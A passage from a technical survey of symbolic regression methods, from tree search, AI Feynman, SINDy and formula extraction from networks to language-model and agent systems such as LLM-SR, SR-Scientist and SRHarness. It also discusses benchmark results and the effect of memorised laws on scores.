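4. It updates the visit counts and average rewards of every node on the path.

The usual rule for the first step, known as UCT, picks the token t with the highest value of

Q(s, t) + c·√( ln N(s) / N(s, t) ).

Here Q(s, t) is the average reward of the formulas tried after adding t to the partial formula s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, t) is the number of times the search chose t from s. The second term is larger for tokens that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.

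We can apply the rule to the ten planet formulas from the deep symbolic regression example, grouped by first token, with c = 0.1. The last column uses the best reward in the rule instead of the average.

| First token | Tries | Average reward | Best reward | UCT value | Value using the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × | 3 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| + | 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
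| √ | 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| − | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ÷ | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

UCT, which uses the average reward, tries − next and ranks ×, the first token of Kepler's law, last. If it used the best reward instead, × would rank first. Averaging causes the same problem here as it did for the ordinary policy gradient on the same formulas. With a larger c, such as 1, both versions would first go back to − and ÷, which have been tried only once each.

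TPSR, which Shojaee and colleagues published in 2023, uses tree search to guide a pretrained transformer. The transformer supplies likely next tokens, and the search scores completed formulas by accuracy and simplicity before choosing a token. This lets TPSR adapt to a dataset without changing the transformer's weights.

Looking ahead is slow because the program must generate many complete formulas to choose each token. In a test in *Vitrify Exact Learning* (Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan, 2026), TPSR returned nothing within 600 seconds on a curve for which seven other programs produced formulas, all of them wrong. Otte and colleagues also warn that a long search on few or noisy data points tends to find formulas that fit the noise. RASR therefore samples 1,024 formulas independently instead of planning ahead.

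Tree search can also work without a pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 method that changes the standard search in two ways. It divides its attempts using a rule designed to find the single highest reward, for the reason the table illustrates. It also borrows mutation and crossover from genetic programming. Ordinary tree search can only extend a partial formula, so an early mistake carries into every formula built on it, whereas a mutation can jump to a different part of the tree.

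### Exact recovery in recent tests

Irwin and colleagues, who were promoting their company's method, compared it with eight existing programs on 120 Feynman equations without noise. Flash-ANSR did best of the eight, recovering 69 equations, ahead of PySR and Operon. The company's method, which looks for a differential equation that the data satisfy, recovered 108. A formula counted as recovered if it agreed with the true one to about one part in 100,000, including at points somewhat beyond the training range. This numerical test is demanding, but it doesn't check whether the two formulas are algebraically equivalent.

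*Func-JEPA* (Moreno Arcas, 2026) did check the algebra. It first trains a transformer on formulas alone, so that formulas with similar values and slopes get similar vectors. A second network learns to map 64 sampled values to the vector of the formula behind them, and a decoder turns that vector into a formula. Func-JEPA then refits the constants, rounds them to simple fractions, and chooses among the candidates by a form of description length. SNIP, a pretrained model from 2024, and *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) also match data with formulas before training a decoder.

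Moreno Arcas gave Func-JEPA and six other programs the same 64 samples from each of 50 functions of one variable, at three levels of noise. PySR and Operon had 20 seconds per function. A formula counted as exact if computer algebra proved it equal to the true one, and as close if its values and slopes were off by at most 0.37% overall.

| Method | Exact, no noise | Exact, 0.1% noise | Exact, 1% noise | Close, no noise | Close, 0.1% noise | Close, 1% noise |
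|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Func-JEPA | 76% | 76% | 62% | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| Operon | 6% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 26% | 0% |
| PySR | 6% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 58% | 18% |
| SNIP | 4% | 0% | 0% | 58% | 30% | 10% |
| NeSymReS | 6% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| MMSR (pretrained) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| E2E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The test favoured Func-JEPA. Moreno Arcas chose functions that were new to it but came from the same families as its training data, such as bell curves and sums of sines. Their constants were whole numbers or simple fractions, which suits a program that rounds. If noise shifts a fitted constant from 3 to 2.98, rounding restores the exact formula, but it would also wrongly change a constant that really was 2.98 to 3. However, Moreno Arcas also rounded the other programs' constants before checking them. By the looser criterion, Operon did as well as Func-JEPA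 on clean data, but Func-JEPA kept a large lead over every other program on noisy data.

Luck also raised Func-JEPA's score on the sample of 50 at the highest noise level. On 300 functions from the same families, it exactly recovered 80% without noise, 63% with 0.1% noise and 45% with 1%.

Moreno Arcas also reports results on less familiar formulas. On 24 classic benchmark problems without noise, PySR found nine exact formulas and Func-JEPA found eight. With 1% noise, PySR found one and Func-JEPA still found eight. The hardest test used 100 random formulas with six to eight operators, while the random formulas in the training data had at most five. Func-JEPA recovered 10% of them from clean data, compared with 17% for PySR. With 1% noise, Func-JEPA recovered 7% and PySR recovered none.

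## Simplifying the problem before the search: symmetries, sparse libraries and formulas extracted from neural networks

The number of possible formulas grows so fast with their length that breaking a long formula into short ones makes the search much smaller. If a program could split a ten-operator formula into two five-operator pieces and search for each separately, the earlier count of about 3 × 10¹⁵ trees would fall to about 62 million. But it is hard to find the split before knowing the formula.

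### AI Feynman

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) uses the fact that formulas in physics tend to have consistent units, symmetries, and parts with no variables in common. The program tries a series of steps in order, and whenever one produces a simpler problem, it starts again from the first step on that problem.

The first step is dimensional analysis. Take two stars that orbit each other, whose period T depends on the distance d between them, their masses m₁ and m₂, and the gravitational constant G. By solving a small set of linear equations, the program finds that √(d³/(G·m₁)) has the units of time, so it divides T by this quantity. It then replaces the four inputs with the only ratio of them that has no units, m₂/m₁:

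T / √(d³/(G·m₁)) = F(m₂/m₁).

Only F, a function of one variable, remains to be found, and it is F(r) = 2π/√(1 + r). The planets' own masses hardly affect their periods, so for them the inputs are the distance a, G and the Sun's mass M, which leaves no ratio for F to depend on. Dimensional analysis alone then gives T = C·√(a³/(G·M)), which is Kepler's third law with one constant to fit. But the user has to know to include G and M, and Kepler, who died before Newton was born, could not have known about G.

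The second step fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. The third is a brute-force search that tries every formula, shortest first, until one fits or time runs out. It works out a single added or multiplied constant automatically, so for the two stars it only has to find 1/√(1 + r), which takes four symbols: r, add one, square root, invert. The program also repeats both steps after transforming the output. Squaring it, for example, turns Kepler's law into T² = a³, which the polynomial fit can find.

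If these steps fail, the program trains a neural network on the data, but only to estimate the unknown function at points where there are no data. The next tests require these estimates.

For example, suppose the data on the stars come without units, with d in Earth–Sun distances, masses in solar masses and T in years. The true formula is then T = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). The program checks whether two inputs matter only through their difference, sum, product or ratio. Stars of 5 and 4 solar masses at a distance of 9 have a period of 9 years, and so do stars of 6 and 3. The data are unlikely to contain both pairs, but the network can estimate both periods. If moving mass from one star to the other in this way never changes the network's output by more than about seven times its error, the program replaces m₁ and m₂ with their sum, s.

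Next, it tests whether the function f(d, s) is a product of one part that depends only on d and another that depends only on s. If it is, then for any fixed values c₁ and c₂,

f(d, s) = f(d, c₂)·f(c₁, s) / f(c₁, c₂).

The program uses the average of each input as its fixed value. If both averages are 4, then for the point d = 9, s = 9, where the period is 9, the network's estimates should be close to f(9, 4) = 13.5, f(4, 9) = 2.667 and f(4, 4) = 4. The test computes 13.5 × 2.667 / 4 = 9, which matches the period. A function that isn't a product fails the test. For d + s, the same calculation gives 13 × 13 / 8 = 21.1, but the true value is 18.

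The problem now splits into two, with one variable each. The first is f(d, 4) = √(d³/4), which becomes a polynomial when squared. The second is f(4, s)/f(4, 4) = 2/√s, which a brute-force search finds quickly. Their product is √(d³/s), and replacing s with m₁ + m₂ gives the law.

This example is short enough that brute force might have solved it without splitting it up. Newton's law of gravitation, written with nine inputs (G, two masses and six coordinates), shows the benefit better. Dimensional analysis reduced the inputs to six, two symmetries reduced them to four, and a separability test separated one of those from the rest. A polynomial fit then solved each piece.

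### How AI Feynman scored against Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, generated 100,000 data points from each, and compared their program with Eureqa, then the strongest program available. They added 20 harder equations from other physics textbooks, and later a set of formulas from another paper, many of them arbitrary combinations of functions.

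| Test set | AI Feynman | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equations from Feynman's lectures | 100% | 71% |
| 20 harder physics equations | 90% | 15% |
| Less physical formulas | 66.7% | 48.9% |

The perfect score is weak evidence, because they had tuned the program on those 100 equations. They chose the 20 harder ones only after fixing its settings, so the 90% is better evidence. The last row suggests that much of the program's strength came from properties that physics formulas tend to have. Without dimensional analysis, it still solved 93 of the 100, relying much more on the network.

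Both failures on the harder set show how much the method depends on finding a way to split the problem. The formula for the power of gravitational waves contains a fifth power, which made the values vary so widely that the network failed to detect the separability, and brute force would have needed about two years. The other formula contained 4π, which took seven symbols to write because the program could not fit constants inside a formula, and brute force would have needed about 100 times the age of the universe.

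The network also needs a lot of clean data. Most equations the program solved without the network needed only ten data points, while the law of gravitation needed a million and tolerated noise of only 0.001%. Researchers have since used the Feynman equations as a standard benchmark, and a later section covers its flaws.

Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *AI Feynman 2.0* that the second version of the method typically tolerated noise and bad data orders of magnitude better than the first. It also returns a Pareto front and uses the network's gradients to find more general kinds of structure. In the star example, changing m₁ slightly has the same effect on the period as changing m₂ by the same amount, whatever the distance. The ratio of the two gradients therefore doesn't depend on d, which shows that the masses can be grouped into a single quantity.

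People still do part of the simplifying. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which applies AI Feynman to the Moon's motion, concludes that automated symbolic regression is still limited because it relies on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates.

### SINDy: choosing from a list of terms

Many scientific laws describe how a system changes from moment to moment. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a method for such laws called SINDy, for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics". It assumes that each variable's rate of change is a sum of a few terms from a list that the user writes in advance. The method has to solve

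Ẋ = Θ(X)·Ξ.

Each row of X holds the values of the variables at one moment, and Ẋ holds their rates of change. Θ(X) is the library, with one column for each candidate term, such as 1, x, y, x², xy or sin x. Ξ contains the coefficients, most of which should be zero.

The user first measures the variables and estimates their rates of change. The program then finds coefficients by ordinary least squares, sets every coefficient smaller in magnitude than a threshold λ to zero, and fits the remaining terms again. It repeats the last two steps, usually only a few times. The method is fast because it doesn't search over trees, but it can't find a constant inside a function, such as the 3 in sin(3x), unless the library already contains sin(3x).

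Their best-known example is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = x(28 − z) − y, ż = xy − (8/3)z.

The system is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to completely different paths. Brunton and colleagues simulated it for 100,000 time steps and gave SINDy all products of x, y and z up to the fifth degree. That makes 56 candidate terms for each of the three equations, or 168 coefficients, of which only seven should be nonzero. SINDy picked the right seven, with values within 0.03% of the true ones. With moderate noise in the rates of change, its first equation was ẋ = −9.9996x + 9.9998y. The recovered equations can't predict one path for long, but they reproduce the overall pattern of motion.

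If the right term is missing from the library, the regression combines the terms it has. The same regression can be applied to the planets, with the period as the target instead of a rate of change. If the library contains only a and a², the best fit is T = 1.12a + 0.207a², which has an R² of 0.999 on the six planets. But it predicts that Neptune, at a distance of 30.07, takes 221 years to orbit the Sun, when it really takes 165. The R² was high even though the correct term, a√a, was missing from the library.

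Brunton and colleagues found that adding fourth- and fifth-degree terms to the library for a simple linear system made the system impossible to identify reliably, because combinations of the extra terms could imitate the right ones. *Ensemble-SINDy* recommends starting with a basic library, such as low-degree polynomials, and enlarging it until the models are sparse and accurate. The library also grows quickly with the number of variables, and *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators* (2026) notes that the method scales badly to high-dimensional problems.

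Even a library that contains the right terms can fail if the data cover too little of the system's behaviour. Brunton and colleagues simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder and summarised it with three variables, x, y and z. The flow eventually settles into a regular oscillation, in which z is approximately x² + y². When they included data from before the flow settled, SINDy found quadratic terms such as xz, which agree with the known physics. When they left those data out, it found cubic terms such as x(x² + y²). These terms are nearly equal once the flow has settled, so the remaining data fit both about equally well.

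Noise is a serious problem because SINDy needs rates of change, which people rarely measure directly. If readings come every 0.001 seconds with an error of about 0.01, estimating the rate from the readings just before and after each moment gives an error of about 7, because the calculation divides the readings' error by a tiny interval. Brunton and colleagues therefore smooth the rates before the regression. In one test with noisy measurements, SINDy chose the right terms but got the cubic coefficients wrong by almost 8%. In the Lorenz test they added noise only to the rates and kept the positions clean, an easier case than most experiments, but even then SINDy chose the wrong terms when there was enough noise.

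The threshold can also remove a true term. If z in the Lorenz system were measured in units 100 times smaller, the coefficient of xz would be −0.01 instead of −1, and a threshold of 0.1 would delete it. Users therefore have to scale their variables sensibly and try several thresholds.

### Extracting formulas from a trained network

AI Feynman uses a neural network to test for structure. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues instead built the structure into the network, then fitted formulas to its parts (*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, 2020).

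They used a graph network, which suits systems of interacting objects. One neural network takes the properties of a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second neural network turns the total into the particle's acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same structure, since particles exert forces on each other in pairs, the forces on each particle add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration.

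This division makes the search much smaller. If the message and the acceleration each had a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once would mean trying 10¹⁸ combinations, instead of two billion formulas when fitting them separately. When the researchers ran Eureqa directly on data from all the particles, it found only meaningless formulas that fitted badly.

The messages also have to be small, because a standard network with 100 numbers per message can spread the force over all of them in a way that no short formula describes. The researchers tried three remedies. A bottleneck limited each message to as many numbers as the space had dimensions. An L1 penalty added the absolute sizes of the message's numbers to the training loss, which pushes most of them to zero. A KL penalty made the numbers random and penalised each one for differing from pure noise. They trained each version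 on eight simulated systems, covering charges, springs and two gravity-like forces, each in two and three dimensions.

| Network | Force laws recovered, of 8 | Prediction error, springs in 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.047 |
| Bottleneck | 8 | 0.046 |
| L1 penalty | 6 | 0.045 |
| KL penalty | 4 | 1.7 |

The standard network predicted the springs about as well as the networks with a bottleneck or an L1 penalty, but the researchers could not extract a force law from it. For the springs, the message in the network with the L1 penalty was approximately (0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy)·(1 − 1/r), where Δx and Δy are the particles' separations in x and y and r is the distance between them. This is the true spring force along a tilted axis. The tilt doesn't matter, because the forces still add up correctly and the second network can undo it.

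The researchers then tried a problem whose answer they didn't know. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense the matter is around a halo from its mass and its neighbours. From one simulation with 215,854 halos, the graph network learned messages in which only one of the 100 numbers carried information. Symbolic regression gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃·Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆·rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

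Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, the M's are masses, rᵢⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, and the C's are seven fitted constants. With its constants refitted to the data, the formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula.

To test generalisation, they removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula again. The new formula had the same form as before, and they fitted its constants only to the remaining 80%.

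| Average error | Halos used for training | Densest 20%, left out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate on the kind of halo it had seen, but its error more than doubled on the densest halos, while the formula's error hardly changed. This was one split of one simulation, so the halos left out of training came from the same simulated universe. The test also doesn't show that the formula generalised better because it was a formula. It has seven constants and the network has hundreds of thousands of weights, so a much smaller network might have generalised better too.

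### Whether the formula is faithful to the network

An extracted formula could be useful as a model of the world or as an explanation of the network, and the dark-matter result shows that these aims can conflict. On the densest halos, the formula had a much lower error than the network, which was only possible because its predictions differed from the network's.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, found the same with the Lorenz system. They trained a network on a single path, converted into high-dimensional data, and replaced its central part with formulas. The network did best on that path, but the formulas predicted much better on average over 200 new ones. The formulas differed from the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned its own coordinates and partly because it had learned the motion imperfectly.

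Extracting a formula can also reveal that a network has not learned the expected law. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict planetary orbits. The predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression on them gave different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's.

A formula is harder to interpret when the network has no known law to learn. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to multiply three-digit numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. The selected formula was x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)). They interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. The term may well describe errors, but the fit gives no evidence that the model computes a sine. The correct formula, x₀·x₁, was also on the Pareto front, so PySR's selection rule affected the explanation.

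A stricter test is to replace part of the network with the formula and measure how much worse the predictions get. Tan and colleagues did this with layers of another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, after compressing each layer's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8. Replacing four of the 28 layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by up to 3 points, equivalent to about 10% higher loss on held-out text. The formulas took less computation to run but only approximated the layers.

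*Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) found a similar trade-off in materials and chemistry, where the original networks generally predicted better than the formulas extracted from them. In one case, cutting a formula from 397 terms to 304 raised its error from 0.0027 to 0.0049 electronvolts, and the shorter formula was still too long for most people to read.

When no short formula matches a network everywhere, another option is to fit one only near a particular input. A method called SLIME does this, and on eight datasets its formulas matched the network's local behaviour better than the straight-line approximations of LIME, a common explanation tool. Such a formula does not describe how the network behaves elsewhere.

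### Networks that are already formulas

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that logical rules extracted after training never fully match the network. It proposes designing the network so that a person can read the rules directly from the weights. Equation learners and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks apply similar ideas to formulas.

Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert introduced the Equation Learner in 2016. Its units compute operations such as sines and products instead of the usual activation functions. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent and pushes most of them to zero, so that the remaining connections form a readable formula. The network's depth limits how complicated the formula can be, and training can stop at a poor solution, as can also happen when fitting constants.

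Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed in 2024, learn a curve on each connection, and their nodes only add. One such network could represent the period of two stars as

T = exp(1.5·ln d − 0.5·ln(m₁ + m₂)).

The first layer adds the masses, the second adds the two logarithmic curves, and the third applies the exponential. The user can plot each curve, remove the unimportant ones, and replace the rest with named functions such as ln. The result is exact only if the learned curves are those functions. A curve learned from a narrow range of masses might fit a logarithm and a square root equally well, so the user still has to choose between formulas, but for one curve at a time.

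### Constraints from units and theory

Knowledge of the subject can also reduce the number of formulas to consider. Units are the simplest case. AI Feynman uses them to combine variables before the search, while the extension of deep symbolic regression to physical units uses them to block invalid formulas as the network generates them. Units alone can't always determine the formula. In the example of the stars, any function of m₂/m₁ has valid units.

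A background theory provides more constraints. AI Descartes, which Cornelio and colleagues tested on binary stars, generates candidate formulas from data and uses logical reasoning to compare them with a set of axioms. According to *A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* (2024), it uses mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a form of optimisation that can choose a formula's structure and constants together. AI-Hilbert uses the theory during the search. Zhang and colleagues describe it as looking for polynomial laws that agree with both the data and the background theory, and producing a formal certificate. Polynomials can also express laws usually written in other forms, such as Kepler's law for two stars: G·(m₁ + m₂)·T² − 4π²·d³ = 0.

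Constraints like these can also rule out the correct formula. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, so a program that accepted only formulas consistent with that theory would have rejected the correct one.

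## Language models and agents that propose equations

Units and axioms can guide a search only after someone has written them in a formal language. Zhang and colleagues point out that much of what scientists know, such as likely causal relationships and plausible mechanisms, is hard to formalize. A language model can use this kind of knowledge as plain text. Because its training data include textbooks and research papers, it can often suggest a suitable form from the variable names alone. If a prompt explains that a is a planet's distance from the Sun and T is the time it takes to orbit, current models will write T = a^1.5 without seeing any data.

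Language models are less reliable at working out constants from columns of numbers, so most systems leave that to an optimiser such as BFGS. In LLM-SR and LaSR, the model proposes formulas inside an evolutionary search. In newer agent systems, it also analyses the data and decides what to try next.

### LLM-SR: equations written as programs

Parshin Shojaee, Kazem Meidani and three co-authors introduced LLM-SR in 2024. It gives a language model a description of the problem and each variable, along with a short Python function to complete. For the planets, the model might write `return params[0] * a ** params[1]`. BFGS then fits the two parameters, giving values close to 1 and 1.5, and LLM-SR stores the function with its error.

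The next prompt shows the model some of the best functions so far and asks for better ones, so the model performs both crossover and mutation. A genetic program swaps random branches, but a language model can combine a growth term from one function with a saturation term from another because the two often occur together in biology. Like PySR, LLM-SR evolves several populations separately. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports that the released code uses ten populations, includes two earlier functions in each prompt and gets four new ones in reply. A typical run makes about 1,000 calls to the model.

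*A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on some of the problems used to test LLM-SR, including the growth of *E. coli* bacteria and real stretching tests on an aluminium alloy. The table gives the NMSE, which is 1 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Method | *E. coli*, inside the training range | *E. coli*, outside it | Aluminium, inside | Aluminium, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
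| uDSR | 0.332 | 5.46 | 0.050 | 0.176 |
| PySR | 0.038 | 1.01 | 0.033 | 0.130 |
| LLM-SR | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| A-SR | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.054 |

Inside the training range, PySR's formula for the bacteria was nearly as good as LLM-SR's. Outside it, PySR's formula did no better than guessing the average, while LLM-SR's error hardly changed. One would expect this if the language model proposes the kinds of growth law that biologists use, since those laws also give sensible values at unusual temperatures or densities. The evidence is thin because it covers only two problems and the figures for the older programs come from LLM-SR's developers. Zhao and colleagues' A-SR gives the model four roles (generator, analyst, simplifier and reviewer) and switches between them according to what has been going wrong in the search.

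### LaSR: a library of concepts in words

Arya Grayeli, Miles Cranmer and colleagues described LaSR, which adds a language model to PySR, in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024). While PySR evolves formulas, the model describes in words what the best ones have in common. It then refines these descriptions, called concepts, and keeps them in a library. Occasionally, LaSR replaces one of PySR's random changes with a formula the model writes when prompted with the concepts.

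In the planet example, an early population might contain a·√(a + 0.2) and a·√a − 0.1. The model could summarise these as "distance times a slowly growing function of distance", which favours formulas like Kepler's law over straight lines. Unlike a formula, this description can also guide changes to formulas that look different.

In LaSR, the language model writes only a tiny share of the formulas. For one comparison, *L2G-SR* (2026) lists 1,000 formulas per problem from the language model and more than 453,000 random mutations from PySR. LaSR is therefore closer to ordinary genetic programming than LLM-SR is, and its results depend heavily on how long the evolutionary part runs.

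### Recalling a law instead of finding it

A model that writes T = a^1.5 from the names alone has memorised the formula rather than inferred it from the data, so the planets are useless as a test of a language model. Memorisation also spoils the Feynman equations as a benchmark. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, propose formulas for the 100 Feynman problems. The error dropped abruptly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search improves gradually.

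Their benchmark, LLM-SRBench, has 239 problems in two groups. The 111 problems of LSR-Transform are Feynman equations solved for a different variable. The period of two stars, in the units used earlier, is T = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). A transformed version would give T, d and m₂ and ask for one star's mass:

m₁ = d³/T² − m₂.

The physics is the same, but fewer textbooks print the law in this form. Shojaee and colleagues kept only equations that computer algebra could solve exactly and that were no longer than the typical original. They also discarded any that a language model could identify without data.

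Each of the 128 problems in LSR-Synth adds an invented term to a familiar law, so a language model can recall only part of the answer. For a chemical reaction, the familiar term might be −kA², where A is the concentration of a substance, and the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The language model GPT-4o suggested both kinds of term. A numerical solver confirmed that the combined equation had a solution, then GPT-4o judged whether the equation was new, and two experts checked that it was plausible.

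The main score is symbolic accuracy, the share of problems for which GPT-4o judged the formula to have the same form as the true one, ignoring the constants. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. The best system at publication, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, scored 31.5% on LSR-Transform (35 of 111 problems). On LSR-Synth, no system averaged more than about 13.5% over all 128 problems. The paper's best score of 28.1% for LSR-Synth is LaSR's result on the 25 materials problems alone. All these scores come from small models of 2024 or earlier, and newer systems have scored far higher.

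Solving for another variable makes recall harder without preventing it, since a model can remember the usual form and rearrange it. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens. They report the share of problems on which a formula's predictions were within 1% of the true values, after dropping the worst 5% of predictions. With Llama 3.1 8B, simply asking for a formula did as well as LLM-SR on LSR-Transform, and worse on every group of LSR-Synth:

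| Problems | Asking directly | LLM-SR |
|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| LSR-Synth, physics | 0% | 6.8% |
| LSR-Synth, materials | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| LSR-Synth, chemistry | 2.8% | 16.7% |
| LSR-Synth, biology | 4.2% | 12.5% |

For this model, *L2G-SR* lists five formulas per problem for asking directly and 1,000 for LLM-SR. If Zhao and colleagues used the same settings, the 995 extra attempts with feedback did not improve results on LSR-Transform. In the benchmark's own test, the same model got only 3.6% of the forms right when asked directly, but it had no data to help it choose among its guesses.

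### SR-Scientist: an agent that examines the data

In LLM-SR, the model receives earlier formulas and their scores, but it can't examine the data to find out why a formula failed. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, adds that ability. Its system is an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools in a loop and reads the results before deciding what to do next.

The agent has two tools. One runs any code it writes to analyse the data. The other takes a formula with blanks for the constants, fits the constants with BFGS and returns the error. For the planets, the agent could divide ln T by ln a, get about 1.5 for every planet except the Earth (where both logarithms are zero), and submit a^1.5. BACON did much the same, but it followed rules that people had written in advance.

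Each round lasts up to 25 turns and has a target error, initially 0.1%. A long conversation would exceed what the model can take in, so each new round starts a new conversation with the three best formulas so far. If the agent reached its last target, the next one is stricter. After up to 40 rounds, the system returns the formula that fits the training data best.

Xia and colleagues tested it on a 129-problem version of LSR-Synth. PySR, which uses no language model, came within 1% on 29.5% of the problems.

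| Language model | LLM-SR | SR-Scientist | SR-Scientist without the data tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | 63.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.1% | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.9% | 48.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 15.5% | – |

Examining the data helped GPT-OSS-120B far more than it helped the other models. GPT-OSS-120B tended to write code to analyze the residuals, the differences between a formula's predictions and the data, while the Qwen and GLM models mostly computed averages and correlations. The smallest model did better inside LLM-SR's fixed procedure than as an agent. Reinforcement learning on 1,024 practice problems raised the score of another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 32.3% to 40.9%.

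Methods that predicted accurately rarely found the right formula. SR-Scientist found the true equation for nine or ten of the 129 problems, depending on the model, and PySR found it for six. The way the data are made may explain part of this gap between accurate prediction and finding the equation. Xia and colleagues modelled their practice problems on the benchmark. For the chemistry, biology and physics problems, they chose a starting state, solved the equation forward in time and sampled 5,000 points from that one path. They used the latest 500 points as the out-of-distribution test.

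On a single path, every variable is a function of time. Suppose a population P starts at 10 and grows at the rate 0.1·P. At time t it is 10·e^(0.1t), so its growth rate is e^(0.1t). The formulas 0.1·P and e^(0.1t) agree at every point on the path, including the latest ones, so neither the training data nor the test can separate them. A second path starting at 20 would separate them, because the rate given by the first formula would double while the rate given by the second would not change. If the benchmark's data have only one path per problem, low symbolic accuracy on LSR-Synth partly reflects problems where the data can't identify the correct formula.

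### AutoSR: a tree of investigations

SR-Scientist carries its best formulas from round to round but not the reasoning behind them, so it may test a bad idea again. Zhang and colleagues designed AutoSR, published in August 2026, to keep that reasoning. Each node of its search tree records a whole investigation, with a formula, the reasons for proposing it, the code and its results, the failed attempts, and a review with a score.

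AutoSR extends its tree of investigations by having one agent propose and test a formula and another criticise and score the work. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search, with the score as the reward, to choose whether to continue a promising investigation or start a new one. An agent continuing an investigation can read everything on its own branch but nothing from the others, so rival explanations develop independently. AutoSR also runs conventional symbolic regression programs alongside the tree search and compares their best formulas with its own in a final report.

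A reviewer can catch problems that don't show up in an error score, such as the extra terms in the ten-node formula for the planets, which only fit rounding errors. But the reviewer is also a language model with the same textbooks in its training data, so when the answer is a known law, it may approve a formula because the formula looks familiar.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoSR on nine problems and recovered a formula algebraically equivalent to the true one every time. Six problems came from the LSR-Transform benchmark and three from another, cp3-bench. The cp3-bench results are the most impressive, since none of twelve published systems had solved those three problems. However, Zhang and colleagues selected all nine problems, and they leave the reliability of repeated runs and the contribution of each component to future work. The results therefore show that AutoSR can work, but not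 how often it would work on a new problem.

### SRHarness, and what happens without names

In October 2026 a group at Tsinghua University released SRHarness, a harness for symbolic regression. A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its tools, stores its results and controls when it continues or starts again. SRHarness provides one interface for analysis, fitting and formula search, stores every candidate formula with its evidence outside the conversation, and can branch, restart or recover a long run. The group released it with MechBench, covered in a later section, which tests whether agents can find the mechanism behind a law.

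The scores come from *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) that closely follows the group's own account. On LSR-Transform, SRHarness recovered 93.69% of the formulas and SR-Scientist 62.16%, both with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the language model. The group then removed the scientific context and the variables' meanings, leaving the agents only unnamed columns of numbers, and also ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on this version. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the total of 111 problems.

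| System | Language model | With names and context | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 104 (93.69%) | 81 (72.97%) |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 69 (62.16%) | 44 (39.64%) |
| Codex | DeepSeek-v4-flash | – | 23 (20.72%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | – | 76 (68.47%) |

Without names, SRHarness solved 23 fewer problems and SR-Scientist solved 25 fewer, a drop of more than a third for SR-Scientist. A good part of both scores therefore depended on the words rather than the numbers. Some of that is probably recall, since a model that reads "gravitational force" and "distance between the masses" can remember Newton's law and rearrange it. Some may be legitimate knowledge, such as that electric charges usually multiply one another. The test can't separate the two, because every law in the set is already known.

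When a scientist has unexplained data, the variables have names, but the model has no known law to recall. The score with names therefore probably overestimates how well the model would do on such data, and the score without names probably underestimates it. Even without names, a model could recognise the planets from the distances 0.387, 0.723, 1 and 1.524 alone, because those numbers are so familiar.

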